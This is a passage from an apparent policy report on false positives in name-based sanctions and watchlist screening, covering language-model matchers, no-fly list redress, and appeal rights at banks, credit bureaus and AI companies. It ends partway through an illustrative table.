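Smith and colleagues tested language models and an older rule-based OpenSanctions matcher on real records instead of synthetic customers. They used samples of up to 9,800 pairs from OpenSanctions Pairs, a collection of 755,540 pairs of records. Each pair is labelled according to whether both records describe the same person, company or other subject. Analysts labelled about two-thirds of the pairs directly, and the other labels followed automatically from those decisions. The table shows the error rates implied by some of the results.

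| Matcher | Different subjects wrongly matched | Same subject missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 62% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The rule-based matcher's 62% is not the rate an ordinary customer would face, because an earlier filter had already removed the easy pairs and OpenSanctions used a low threshold so that analysts would see almost every possible match. The comparison still shows that a good model can remove most false matches between similar records while missing few true ones. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest false matches but missed far more true ones than the other models in the table.

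The language models mostly made two kinds of error. They missed matches between names in different scripts, such as Latin and Arabic. Fewer than 4% of the pairs crossed scripts, so a model could do badly on those and still get an excellent overall score. The models also treated tiny discrepancies, such as a date off by one day, as proof that two people were different. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the same mistake with dates in Huyut's test.

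Smith and colleagues told the models to treat two records as the same unless they found a contradiction, and not to count missing information as a difference. These instructions are sensible for merging records about listed people, but a bank that used them to review customers would flag an innocent Khalid Mehmood whenever the list entry had only his name and country, because nothing in the entry would contradict the match.

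### Whether review by models narrows the gap between groups

None of these three studies reports false positives by the origin of people's names. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names, Huyut combined all innocent customers, and Smith and colleagues combined names from every language. None tested an AI company's sign-up check either. The studies offer evidence that language models reduce the total number of false positives, but any effect on the gap between groups has to be inferred.

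In the hypothetical service with 10 million sign-ups, the gap between the heavily flagged community and everyone else depends on how many false positives the model clears in each group.

| False positives cleared by the model | Community still flagged | Others still flagged | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.22% | 36 |
| 92% in both groups | 0.64% | 0.018% | 36 |
| 98% in the community, 92% elsewhere | 0.16% | 0.018% | 9 |
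| 80% in the community, 92% elsewhere | 1.6% | 0.018% | 90 |

In the last row, the model clears 64,000 of the 80,000 people flagged in the community, but community members become 90 times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. Most of the 80,000 would still be better off with the model.

The ratio should fall if the community's false positives come mainly from names that are similar but different, because a language model can recognise that Mohammed Hassan and Mohammed Hussein have different surnames. It should rise if they come mainly from exact namesakes of people whose entries have no birth date. Newer language models than those tested may make fewer mistakes with names, but they cannot compare a birth date that the entry lacks.

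Communities where many people share a few names probably have more exact namesakes, so the ratio could easily rise even as the total falls. Before buying a model, a company can check this by counting how many of its false positives are exact matches and how many of the matching entries have a birth date.

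## What the no-fly list shows about misidentified travellers

The no-fly list is the best-documented case of what happens to people after a name check wrongly flags them, because air travellers in the United States have a single government redress program, opened in 2007, that federal auditors have examined closely. When a bank clears a customer, by contrast, the clearance applies only at that bank. The official figures on the no-fly list leave out the ethnicity and religion of the people wrongly flagged.

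### A senator, a schoolgirl and twelve Robert Johnsons

Before Secure Flight, airlines made the first match on names alone. The TSA's lists included dates of birth, but reservations generally did not. The vast majority of these matches were false positives, according to *Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security Traveler Redress Inquiry Program* (2009), an audit by the inspector general of the TSA's parent department. A flagged passenger could not choose a seat or print a boarding pass until an airline employee had checked their identity.

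Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing in August 2004 that airline staff had stopped him several times because his name resembled one on the list, and that the problem took weeks to sort out. Rosenzweig and Jonas used his case to show why these errors are hard to correct. The TSA knew that Kennedy was not the listed man, but it couldn't simply delete the entry that kept matching him.

Children were also misidentified. The Associated Press reported in August 2005 that airlines had held up babies whose names matched the list. CBS News' *Unlikely Terrorists On No Fly List* (2006) gave the example of Susan Becker, 14. Her name was an alias of Susanne Albrecht, a member of the Baader-Meinhof group, which carried out attacks in West Germany in the 1970s. Anyone who saw Susan would have known she was too young to be Albrecht, but her name was checked first.

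For the same broadcast, *60 Minutes* brought together twelve men named Robert Johnson, who said they had trouble nearly every time they flew. One estimated that it had happened 15 to 20 times, and another said close to 100. Security staff had strip-searched one man. Another could enter any military base in the country with his military ID but had trouble boarding a plane. Donna Bucella, who ran the FBI's screening center, said the men would be inconvenienced whenever they tried to check in at a kiosk or at the kerb, because they shared a name with a known or suspected terrorist.

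Bucella also defended keeping dead people on the list, which in March 2006 still included 14 of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. She argued that someone else might travel under a dead person's identity. That is possible, but the entry would also keep flagging living namesakes. In the *FBI's Terrorist Screening Center Statement Regarding October 8, 2006 60 Minutes Segment (2006)*, the center objected that the program "did not fully represent" its work.

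These cases are good evidence of how the check failed. An alias listed without a birth date could get the same innocent man stopped dozens of times, even if he held high office or a security clearance. The cases also show that the problem affected people without Arabic names.

The publicised cases can't show who was affected most. *60 Minutes* looked for men named Robert Johnson who had been stopped, so its twelve examples don't show whether the thousands of others with that name were stopped too. Campaigners chose their examples in a similar way. The American Civil Liberties Union's list, *Unlikely Suspects*, includes a former US attorney and an airline pilot who had served in the Gulf War. A senator or a baby makes a good news story because they are obviously not terrorists. A young man named Mohammed Hassan who missed a flight because his name matched one on the list was much less likely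 to be on television.

The ACLU's list also includes Nelson Mandela, who was on the watchlist himself rather than sharing a name with someone who was. Congress had to pass a law to remove him.

Even if most of the people wrongly flagged had English names, a small minority could still have had a much higher error rate.

### From application to redress number

DHS launched its Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP) in February 2007. Before then, several agencies ran their own complaint procedures, and travellers had to work out which agency was responsible. The program accepts complaints about airport screening, border inspections and some visa and passport problems.

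The traveller fills in a form, signs a privacy release and supplies copies of identity documents. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the program set incomplete applications aside until the missing documents arrived. Staff from the TSA and the border agency then decided which offices should review the case.

If the case concerns a watchlist record, it goes to the Threat Screening Center, the FBI-run office that maintains the watchlist. Reviewers there first determine whether the applicant is the person in the record. If so, they consider whether that person still belongs on the list. If the record is about someone else, the applicant has been misidentified, and the TSA adds them to its Cleared List.

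The program then sends the traveller a letter, which may state that the agencies have made any necessary changes to the traveller's records and may include a seven-digit redress control number. The traveller enters this number when booking a flight. According to GAO, people on the Cleared List who use their number correctly should no longer be delayed by being mistaken for someone on the watchlist. Someone who forgets the number, or whose travel agent leaves it out, may set off the old alert again.

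The letter generally does not reveal whether the applicant is on the watchlist, because the government fears that listed people would change their behaviour or destroy evidence. As a result, innocent people who share a listed person's name don't learn whether a name match caused their trouble, and they have to fly again to find out whether the application worked.

The redress program often failed in its early years. Most complaints concerned watchlist misidentifications at airports. The main remedy for these was the Cleared List, which airlines seldom used. The inspector general concluded that the remedy made no difference to the travel of most people who applied. The director of the TSA's redress office signed nearly all of the letters assuring travellers that the government had reviewed their cases and made any necessary corrections, but he had no authority over most of the agencies involved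 and could not know whether this was true.

Secure Flight moved the matching to the TSA, which solved the problem of airlines ignoring the Cleared List. Other weaknesses have lasted longer. In March 2025, 18 years after the redress program opened, GAO asked the responsible agencies to set overall time limits for handling watchlist complaints. GAO made 24 recommendations on listing and redress, and the agencies accepted all those addressed to them, but by August 2025 they had fully carried out only one.

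US citizens, nationals and permanent residents whom the government has barred from flying can go through two more stages after the ordinary procedure. They can first ask for confirmation that they are on the No Fly List and, where possible, the reasons. They can then submit evidence in reply. In the last stage, the head of the TSA can keep them on the list, downgrade or remove them, or send the case back to the Threat Screening Center.

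Between December 2021 and September 2023, only nine people asked for more information about why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of that period, the government had downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open. One person reached the last stage and stayed on the list. These stages are for people who are actually on the No Fly List, so they don't help travellers who only share a listed person's name. Foreign citizens can't use them even if they are listed.

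### What the complaint figures measure

DHS TRIP receives between 20,000 and 30,000 applications a year, and about 2% of applicants match a watchlist record. The volume has changed little since the program began. The inspector general counted 47,825 applications by October 2008, or about 29,000 a year.

Most of the other 98% probably never set off an alert, so they would not count as false positives. GAO's analysis of complaints from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023 illustrates this.

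| Result of the inquiry | Inquiries | Share of all inquiries | Share of watchlist-related inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to the watchlist | About 19,700 | 98.5% | – |
| On the watchlist, no change | 171 | 0.9% | 59% |
| On the watchlist, removed | 88 | 0.4% | 31% |
| On the watchlist, downgraded | 9 | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| Misidentified as being on the watchlist | 21 | 0.1% | 7% |

The people in the first row had trouble for some other reason. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counted at least 22 reasons the TSA or the border agency may give a traveller extra screening. They found that random selection accounts for the vast majority of the screenings the TSA decides on in advance. A traveller picked at random three times in a row could reasonably suspect they were on a watchlist and apply, but they would have no name match to correct.

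In 2022, 370 people complained that they were listed, and 9 of them were. The other 361 were not listed, but that doesn't mean the government had confused them with anyone who was. The 9 probably covers a narrower list or group than GAO's figures do, since GAO counted 268 inquiries from listed people in less than two years.

GAO's count of 21 misidentifications has the opposite problem, because it leaves out most of the people who could have been misidentified. It excludes foreign visitors, as well as anyone who showed a passport at the counter, boarded the plane and never complained. People who don't know why they are being stopped may not think of applying. The Hook's *Bob and weave* describes another Robert Johnson, a frequent business traveller whom border officers had regularly pulled aside since 2001. He learned the likely reason only when he heard about the other twelve from the *60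 Minutes* broadcast.

Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* points out that people with problems outside travel, such as drawn-out police stops or frozen bank accounts, can't use the program at all. The article is by long-time campaigners for changes to the watchlist.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, has a better measure of matching errors. In January 2025 it reported that 40% of the people initially flagged as potential watchlist matches turned out not to match, according to Just Security. That percentage covers only people who were flagged, so it doesn't show how likely a traveller is to be wrongly flagged.

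The 40% is not far below the roughly one half that GAO found for 2003 to 2006. If both figures describe the same stage of the process, the share of false alerts has fallen only a little in almost 20 years. Matching may still have improved considerably. Secure Flight can clear a passenger by date of birth before anyone refers the case for a closer look, so the number of wrong referrals may have fallen a great deal while their share stayed high.

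The gap between 40% and the 7% in GAO's figures shows how unrepresentative complaints are. If 40% of potential matches are wrong, there are two wrong matches for every three correct ones. At that ratio, we would expect about 179 inquiries from misidentified people alongside the 268 from listed people, but there were only 21. One likely explanation is that a misidentified traveller often gets through after a few minutes, while a listed person is stopped repeatedly until they complain.

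The share of alerts that are false is probably well above 40% for Americans. Very few people on the watchlist are US citizens or permanent residents, but Americans make up a large share of the travellers US agencies screen. True matches are therefore much rarer among Americans, and false ones should make up more of their alerts.

The 88 removals represent about a third of the complaints from listed people. This doesn't show that a third of the watchlist is wrong, because people who know they have done nothing are more likely to apply than people who have something to hide. Some of the 88 may have belonged on the list at first and been removed when their circumstances changed, for example after they cut ties with a suspect. Others may have been listed because of bad information. GAO's totals do not separate these two groups.

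### Evidence on Muslim travellers

No official figures break down misidentified travellers by ethnicity, religion or the origin of their names. In 2023, Senate committee staff recommended that DHS report every year on all its extra screening and whether it falls more heavily on particular communities. According to Just Security, the oversight board did not examine long-standing complaints about the watchlist's effect on Muslim travellers. GAO interviewed two civil rights groups, the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) and the Arab American Anti-Discrimination Committee, but warned that its interviews could not be generalised.

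Survey evidence suggests that Muslims have more trouble at airports, but does not show why. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 18% of US Muslims said that airport security had singled them out in the previous year because of their religion. The survey included people who had not flown, so the figure would be higher among those who had. Respondents could have given this answer because an officer reacted to a headscarf, because a random selection felt deliberate, or because their name was falsely matched to one on the watchlist. They also had no way of knowing whether they were on the watchlist themselves.

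The TSA's complaint records have a similar limitation. According to Senate staff, the agency receives thousands of discrimination complaints a year about its screening. Muslim, Arab and South Asian Americans also told the staff that their children now face the same delays they do. An inherited surname could explain some of these delays, but so could appearance, travel to certain countries or a relative on the watchlist.

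Most of the court cases concern people on the list rather than people who share a name with someone on it. The clearest example of a wrongful listing is Rahinah Ibrahim, a Muslim doctoral student from Malaysia at Stanford University. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. An FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by filling in a form incorrectly, and in 2014 a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records. The name check had correctly matched her to the entry on the list, so a better matching formula or a date of birth would not have helped her. As a foreign citizen, she also couldn't have used the extra stages of redress that exist now.

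Those stages came out of another lawsuit, *Latif v. Holder*, brought by US citizens and permanent residents who could not fly, many of them Muslim. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled that DHS TRIP violated their right to due process because it gave them no explanation and no real chance to reply. Several courts have since found the revised procedure constitutional, according to the Senate staff. The lawsuit helped people on the No Fly List but not people with similar names.

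Just Security makes the most direct argument that listing is biased. Officials who nominate someone to the watchlist may consider race, ethnicity, religion or national origin, as long as it is not the only reason. Just Security calls this safeguard meaningless, because a nomination could rest almost entirely on someone's religion plus one minor fact. It also cites CAIR's finding that nearly all the names in the leaked files were Muslim. The government says it lists people only on reasonable suspicion of terrorism or, in some cases, for their links to suspects. The public can't test either view, because the evidence behind individual listings is secret.

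Wrongful listings also contribute to misidentification, though none of this evidence measures it. When officials list a Muslim without good reason, they add a name, and often several spellings of it, to the list the software checks everyone else against. The listed person may eventually win a court case and come off the list, but people with the same name will have had the same trouble in the meantime, probably without knowing why.

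The leaked lists consist largely of Muslim names, and many Muslims share a few very common ones, which suggests that Muslim travellers have a higher false positive rate than other Americans. Nobody outside the government has been able to confirm this by counting the misidentified passengers, and the agencies that could count them do not record the information needed to compare groups.

### Canada's misidentified children

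Canada has had its own no-fly list since 2007, and for more than a decade it also left the name matching to airlines. On December 31, 2015, an airline delayed six-year-old Adam Ahmed at Toronto's main airport as he and his father were leaving for a hockey game in Boston. His father posted a photograph of the check-in screen online. Other families came forward with similar stories and formed a campaign group, No Fly List Kids.

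Children who were wrongly flagged should have been easy to clear because of their age. In January 2016 the public safety minister, Ralph Goodale, reminded airlines that they did not need to carry out the extra identity checks on passengers under 18. The families wanted a permanent solution, because each airline ran its own check, a clearance for one flight did not carry over to the next, and their children would eventually turn 18.

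Canada's 2018 budget set aside C$81.4 million over five years for a central screening system and a redress program. Most of that was for replacing the airlines' checks, so the fair comparison is with the cost of Secure Flight. According to CBS News, the United States had spent an estimated $144 million on Secure Flight by 2006 without having it in operation. A law passed in 2019 allowed the Canadian government to do the matching itself and allowed the minister to tell parents that their child was not on the list. American parents do not normally get that answer from DHS TRIP.

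Since November 2020, travellers whose names resemble an entry on Canada's list have been able to apply for a Canadian Travel Number. They give it to the airline when they book, much as Americans do with a redress control number, and the government's system uses it to tell them apart from the listed person. The number works only for the Canadian list. A Canadian child whose name matches an entry on the American list needs a second number, from DHS TRIP, and a parent has to remember to enter the right one.

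## How appeal procedures compare

A redress number lets a traveller correct a false match once and use the correction with every US airline. People wrongly flagged by a bank, a credit bureau or an AI company usually have no equivalent and must rely on whatever appeal that organisation offers.

### Six tests

How much an appeal helps a namesake depends on six things:

1. whether anyone tells them that they have been flagged
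2. whether they learn the reason, ideally including the watchlist entry they resemble
3. what they must hand over
4. who decides, and how fast
5. whether the correction lasts
6. whether it carries over to other organisations that use the same list

The last two matter more to a namesake than to most people who appeal, because a namesake can win an appeal and then set off the same alert again. One successful appeal can settle the matter for a user banned because a filter misread a joke.

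| Test | US traveller redress | Banks | US credit bureaus | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told? | No, they only notice the delays | Often only if the review holds something up | Yes, if a lender refuses them because of the report | Usually, once the account stops working |
| Reason given? | Generally not | Mostly up to the bank | They can ask to see their file | Sometimes, in general terms |
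| What they hand over | A form, copies of ID and a privacy release | Whatever the bank asks for | Proof of identity and details of the dispute | Account details, sometimes an ID and a selfie |
| Who decides, and how fast | Government agencies, with no overall time limit as of GAO's 2025 review | The bank, with no general time limit | The bureau, normally within 30 days | The company, in about two business days or with no stated limit |
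| Does it last? | Yes, if they give the number when booking | Yes, if the bank records it | Only if the bureau also stops the next match | No promise |
| Does it carry over? | To other airlines, but not to banks or other countries | No | No | No |

None of the four procedures passes every test. Traveller redress is best at making corrections last but worst at explaining them, and credit bureaus have the firmest deadline.

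### What a bank customer can ask for

A flagged customer's most useful question to a bank is which list entry they matched, because the answer determines which document would clear them. Banks have not always thought customers should know this. BankersOnline's *Dealing with positive OFAC matches* (2005) suggested that staff could tell the customer their name was similar to a listed one and they needed to contact OFAC, or, if staff wanted the customer out of the branch, refuse the service and promise a written explanation.

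The customer can also ask the bank to investigate before it acts. OFAC recommends that banks talk to the agency before blocking a transaction, unless the match is exact. That exception leaves out people with exactly the same name as a listed person, who most need someone to check more than the name. Because this is only a recommendation to banks, a customer can quote it but probably can't enforce it.

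The Treasury's delisting procedure lets listed people argue for their removal, but it doesn't help a namesake, because the entry belongs to someone else. If a bank has frozen a namesake's money, the namesake needs what OFAC calls a Compliance Release, which covers mistaken identity and typing errors. Only the organisation that blocked the property can apply for one, so the customer has to persuade the bank that it made a mistake and then wait for it to apply. If the bank only refused to open an account, it holds no property to release, and the customer can only complain to the bank. British customers can also take an unresolved complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge after eight weeks.

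### Disputing a credit report

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people more definite rights. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so and name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute anything in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, must correct or delete whatever it can't verify, and must send the applicant the result. The appeals court in Sandra Cortez's case held that the Act covers sanctions alerts.

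These rights work best for a wrong fact in a file, such as a loan that belongs to someone else. A name match is harder to delete. If the bureau's software checks the name against the sanctions list again for each lender, deleting one alert does not prevent the next. The bureau also has to record that this person is not the one on the list. Saad Ali Muhammad, the Chicago car buyer, complained and still had the alert on his report.

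A correction at one bureau does not bind the other two. It is doubtful whether the Act would help someone refused a chatbot account. Their lawyer would have to show that the screening vendor was acting as a consumer reporting agency, when it may only have compared a few details with public lists.

### Appeals at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The three companies let people appeal when their accounts are closed or restricted, whatever the reason for the action. None has a separate appeal process for people whose name matches one on a list.

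OpenAI asks users to appeal through the link in the deactivation email, or through an online form if they can't open the email. Users who lost access without getting an email can contact support by chat. Anthropic requires users to sign in to the banned account to reach its appeal form. Google users sign in, read an explanation and select "Start Appeal", according to Google's *Your account is disabled*.

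| Company | What the user needs | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | User ID, organisation ID and relevant context | "As promptly as possible" |
| Anthropic | A working login to the banned account | No limit, and slower than usual at present |
| Google | A login, a written explanation and another email address | Two business days for most requests |

Google's two-day figure comes from its *Recovering a disabled account*, where Google warns that some requests take longer. For some violations, Google reviews at most two appeals and closes any others. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) sets a target of ten business days for reports, appeals and complaints. Because it deals with illegal and harmful content, the target may not cover a British user blocked over a sanctions match. OpenAI also says there that it will follow up only if it needs more information or has some to share,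 so a user who hears nothing can't tell whether the review is over.

These routes suit account holders much better than people refused at sign-up, who may have no login or user ID. For them, a review during sign-up matters more than an appeal. OpenAI can order a manual review after a match, which could clear a namesake before any refusal, but it does not publish how often this happens. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* warns that the company makes no exceptions for people asked to prove who they are, and that it may deactivate the accounts of those who don't complete the check.

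A namesake would also have trouble finding out that sanctions were the problem. Of the three companies' help pages on closed accounts, only Google's lists being a sanctioned party among the common reasons. Google may also disable "any affiliated accounts", so a wrong match could in principle disable the account of a colleague or a family business. Google does not explain how it identifies sanctioned parties, and nothing shows that it does so by name alone. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that OpenAI "may" notify users with the details and reasons. It promises that OpenAI will reverse its action if an appeal succeeds, but not that it will keep the same alert from recurring.

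What a user can do after losing an appeal depends on where they live. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* commit the company to acting "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account, and let users go to their local courts. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply in most other places, users must go to arbitration unless they opted out within 30 days of creating the account, though they can bring an individual claim in a small claims court. They can't join a class action like the one that covered Sergio Ramirez and thousands of others flagged by TransUnion, and few people would arbitrate alone over a chatbot subscription.

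Users' reports suggest that the procedures can work badly, though none concerns names. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. The reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told those affected to open a support ticket. In *Requesting Help*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer with a suspended project found that the appeal form allowed only 500 characters. Another had received only an automatic acknowledgement in ten days.

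### Anthropic's identity check

On July 8, 2026, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow age and identity checks. The change covers only consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), so it excludes business plans and the developer platform. CyberInsider reported that the new policy lets Anthropic collect images of an identity document, the information on it, photographs or video of the user, and a template of their facial geometry.

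According to SC Media, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the verification was for a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it let them appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. The Miami Herald pointed out that the company's own wording is broader. Anthropic tells users they may see a verification prompt when they use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks".

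None of these accounts links the flags to names. In April, a spokesperson said the checks followed activity suggesting fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). Anthropic also cites legal obligations as a reason for verifying people. Those could include sanctions law, but that is a guess.

An ID would be better evidence against a name match than against a suspicion of fraud. A reviewer can compare the full name and date of birth on a passport with a watchlist entry, whereas a fraudster can have a genuine passport. A passport helps less when the entry has no date of birth, as in Sean Byrne's case.

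Anthropic's identity check requires an original, physical, unexpired document, and may also require a live selfie taken on a phone. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems when it reviews an appeal. Users get several attempts and can contact Anthropic if every attempt fails.

### European rights to contest a decision

Europeans have some rights that do not depend on a company's terms. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the company must let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. In the third, the authorising law must provide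 suitable safeguards.

The GDPR covers any AI service offered to people in the EU, but Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refused sign-up for a free chatbot may not qualify, because the person can use another one. A freelance programmer who loses a paid account in the middle of a job has a better case, and so does a security researcher who can't get a restricted model needed for work. If Article 22 applies to the researcher, OpenAI's rule that support staff cannot override a verification decision looks hard to defend, unless someone else at the company can override it. An output filter that ends a chat over the name David Mayer would probably fall outside the article.

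In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice limited the defence that a company's staff make the final decision. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's match could count as an automated decision if an AI company almost always follows it. A company can also argue that sanctions law requires the check, but only for the EU's own list. A match only with the US list would need another justification, because American law is not the law of the EU or a member state.

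The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is stricter, but it applies to fewer organisations. From July 2027, banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties must meet certain conditions to use automated processes or AI systems for decisions about customers. Huyut explains that Article 76(5) requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on them. The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision.

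A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision, whereas Article 76(5) requires human review, and the customer can still get an explanation and challenge the decision.

Article 76(5) will not cover ordinary chatbot sign-ups, because offering a model does not by itself give an AI company a bank's anti-money-laundering duties. The article would apply to a bank that used a language model to review alerts, whoever built the model. It could also apply to an AI company's subsidiary that became a licensed payment firm. How much the article helps will depend on what regulators accept as "meaningful". An analyst who has to confirm 1,000 of a model's decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to read a list entry and a customer's file.

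A third law, the Digital Services Act, gives users an internal complaint procedure and access to outside dispute bodies. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature and several other services, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. The Act's complaint and dispute rights concern decisions about content, so they may well not protect a user who is blocked because of who they appear to be, before they type anything.

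The outside bodies can do little without the company's cooperation, even when they have jurisdiction. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, mostly about social media. More than 3,300 were within its scope, and it had decided about 1,500 of those, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube sent it no content to examine, and it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. The centre also said that such bodies are little known.

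### Who gets through an appeal

Most people whose accounts are banned never appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals for the first half of 2026. The table also includes two earlier periods from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
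|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5 | 11% |

These bans are for all kinds of violations, and Anthropic doesn't report how many, if any, involved a name. We also can't work out how many bans were wrong from the 42,000 successful appeals in the latest period. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is surely too high, because people who run spam accounts rarely appeal. But some innocent people must have given up without appealing too, and we can't distinguish them from the spammers in these figures.

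Anthropic doesn't break appeals down by language or nationality either, so the evidence that access is unequal is indirect. Small disadvantages at each stage of an appeal add up. Suppose a wrongly flagged person has to learn that an appeal exists, understand the form, have the right document, be willing to send it and persist until there is a decision. If 90% of one group get through each stage, 59% finish. If 75% of another group do, only 24% finish. If 10,000 people in each group are wrongly flagged and every completed appeal succeeds, about 4,100 people in the first group stay blocked and 7,600 in the second. For groups of equal size, that is a disparity ratio of about 1.9, even though the software flagged both at the same rate.

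Document requirements are the most visible obstacle. Anthropic does not accept temporary paper IDs, digital IDs or photocopies. OpenAI requires an unexpired physical ID from a supported country or territory to verify people for its developer platform. These rules make forgery harder, but they also shut out a refugee whose only document is a paper permit, or someone whose embassy has stopped renewing passports. People in that position often come from countries under sanctions or at war, and names from those countries are common on the lists.

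Fear may stop others from appealing. An application for traveller redress goes to the Department of Homeland Security, which also enforces immigration law. Someone whose husband or mother lacks legal status could reasonably prefer an hour's delay at the airport to sending the department copies of their own documents. Little evidence supports the allegation that Persona passes OpenAI users' data to the US government, but anyone who believes it has a reason not to upload a passport.

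Appeals are easier for people who write well and have time to spare. A lawyer can explain in 500 characters why a match is wrong, while someone writing in a third language may not manage it in 5,000. OpenAI warns that it may act against users who submit "manifestly unfounded" complaints. This is a sensible rule against abuse, but it could deter honest people who are unsure of their English. People paid by the hour lose money while they fill in forms. Some errors get fixed through publicity instead of the official route. Mr Khan received an apology from the head of Epic Games within hours, which few people with the same name could expect.

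A company can look for errors that appeals miss by reviewing a random sample of flagged people who did not appeal. It could then compare the share who were wrongly flagged in each language or country. If that share was much higher among Arabic speakers, for example, the company's count of successful appeals would understate how often it wrongly flags them.

### Clearing someone once

An appeal corrects only one decision. If someone who shares a listed person's name joins ten services that screen against the same list, and each wrong match takes an hour to sort out, they lose ten hours. They may lose more when a service rechecks its users. They would need to apply only once for a lasting clearance.

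Banks' false hit lists are a limited version of this. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* leaves US firms responsible for designing their own controls, so a customer cleared at one bank is not automatically cleared at the next.

A clearance can also remain in place after the reason for it no longer applies. Thompson, in *False Hits"?*, describes a bank whose software flagged a business customer because its name contained the word "Persian". The bank treated this as a false hit. Dealing with the customer, a carpet company, was later prohibited, but the clearance remained. BMO Harris, which had taken over the bank, faced an enforcement action as a result, and Dinsmore concludes that firms must keep lists of cleared customers up to date. The safest clearance therefore covers only one customer and one list entry, as of a specific date. It should lapse when the entry or the customer's details change,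 and it should never clear everyone who has the name.

Within one company, a clearance record needs only an account number, an entry number and a date, and the company could delete the passport scan once a reviewer had looked at it. A clearance that works across companies is less private. Someone has to keep a register of innocent people who resemble terrorists or sanctioned officials, or give each of them a certificate to carry. If the register were stolen, it would embarrass the people in it and help criminals choose whom to impersonate. Each clearance number also has to be tied to a name and birth date, or a listed person could use someone else's.

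It is unclear who would issue a clearance number. OFAC does not confirm false positives. Persona is well placed, since its chief executive acknowledges that the same people get flagged at one organisation after another, but he also says that the watchlist service it runs for OpenAI stores no user data, so it would have to start storing some. Companies might also come to expect the number and turn away anyone named Mohammed Hassan who had not applied for one. A voluntary clearance, which the user can show or withhold, still seems worth having for people who are flagged often, though an ordinary appeal is less intrusive for someone flagged once in ten years.

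Security officials have a serious argument for telling flagged people little, since travellers who learn they are on a secret watchlist may change their behaviour. Nor can an agency give answers only to people who are not listed, because anyone who got no answer could then infer that they are.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for an AI company that checks public sanctions lists. Sanctioned people can already look up their entries on OFAC's website, so the company reveals very little by telling a user which entry they resemble and asking for a date of birth. It has better reason to withhold the matching score and the threshold, since a listed person could use them to find a spelling that passes. US law also forbids banks to reveal that they have filed a suspicious-activity report, but that doesn't prevent them from telling a customer that a name needs checking.

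## Estimating the burden on different populations

To estimate how false positives burden different groups, a company needs to know how common each name is, which names match its watchlist, how often a second identifier clears people, and what a flag costs them. For any one group:

false positive rate = sum, over all names, of (share of the group with the name × match × chance that the second identifier fails to clear the person)

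burden = false positive rate × number of people in the group × average cost per flagged person

"Match" is 1 if the name reaches the threshold against any entry on the list, and 0 if it doesn't. If the company checks only names, the chance that the second identifier fails is 1 for everyone. The rate counts each flagged person once, so repeat flags and failed appeals belong in the cost:

average cost = flags per person × cost of clearing a flag + chance of staying blocked × cost of losing the account

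For example, suppose 300 people in a group of one million share a listed name. If a birth-year check clears 59 of every 60, five people remain flagged. If each loses two hours, the group's burden is ten hours.

### An illustration with 100 million sign-ups

The example uses a service with 100 million active users, about the number OpenAI had when it was choosing a screening vendor, according to Persona. The rest of the set-up is invented. Sixty million users have English names, 20 million Spanish, 15 million Arabic and 5 million Korean. The watchlist has 12 people, three from each naming culture. In each group of three, one person has a name so rare that no user shares it. The table shows the other eight people.

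| Listed name | Same spelling, per million in the group | Variants included, per million | Birth year on the entry? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Smith | 130 | 143 | Yes | Published estimate |
| Patricia Smith | 80 | 88 | Yes | Published counts of each part, multiplied |
| Maria Garcia | 400 | 440 | Yes | Published estimate |
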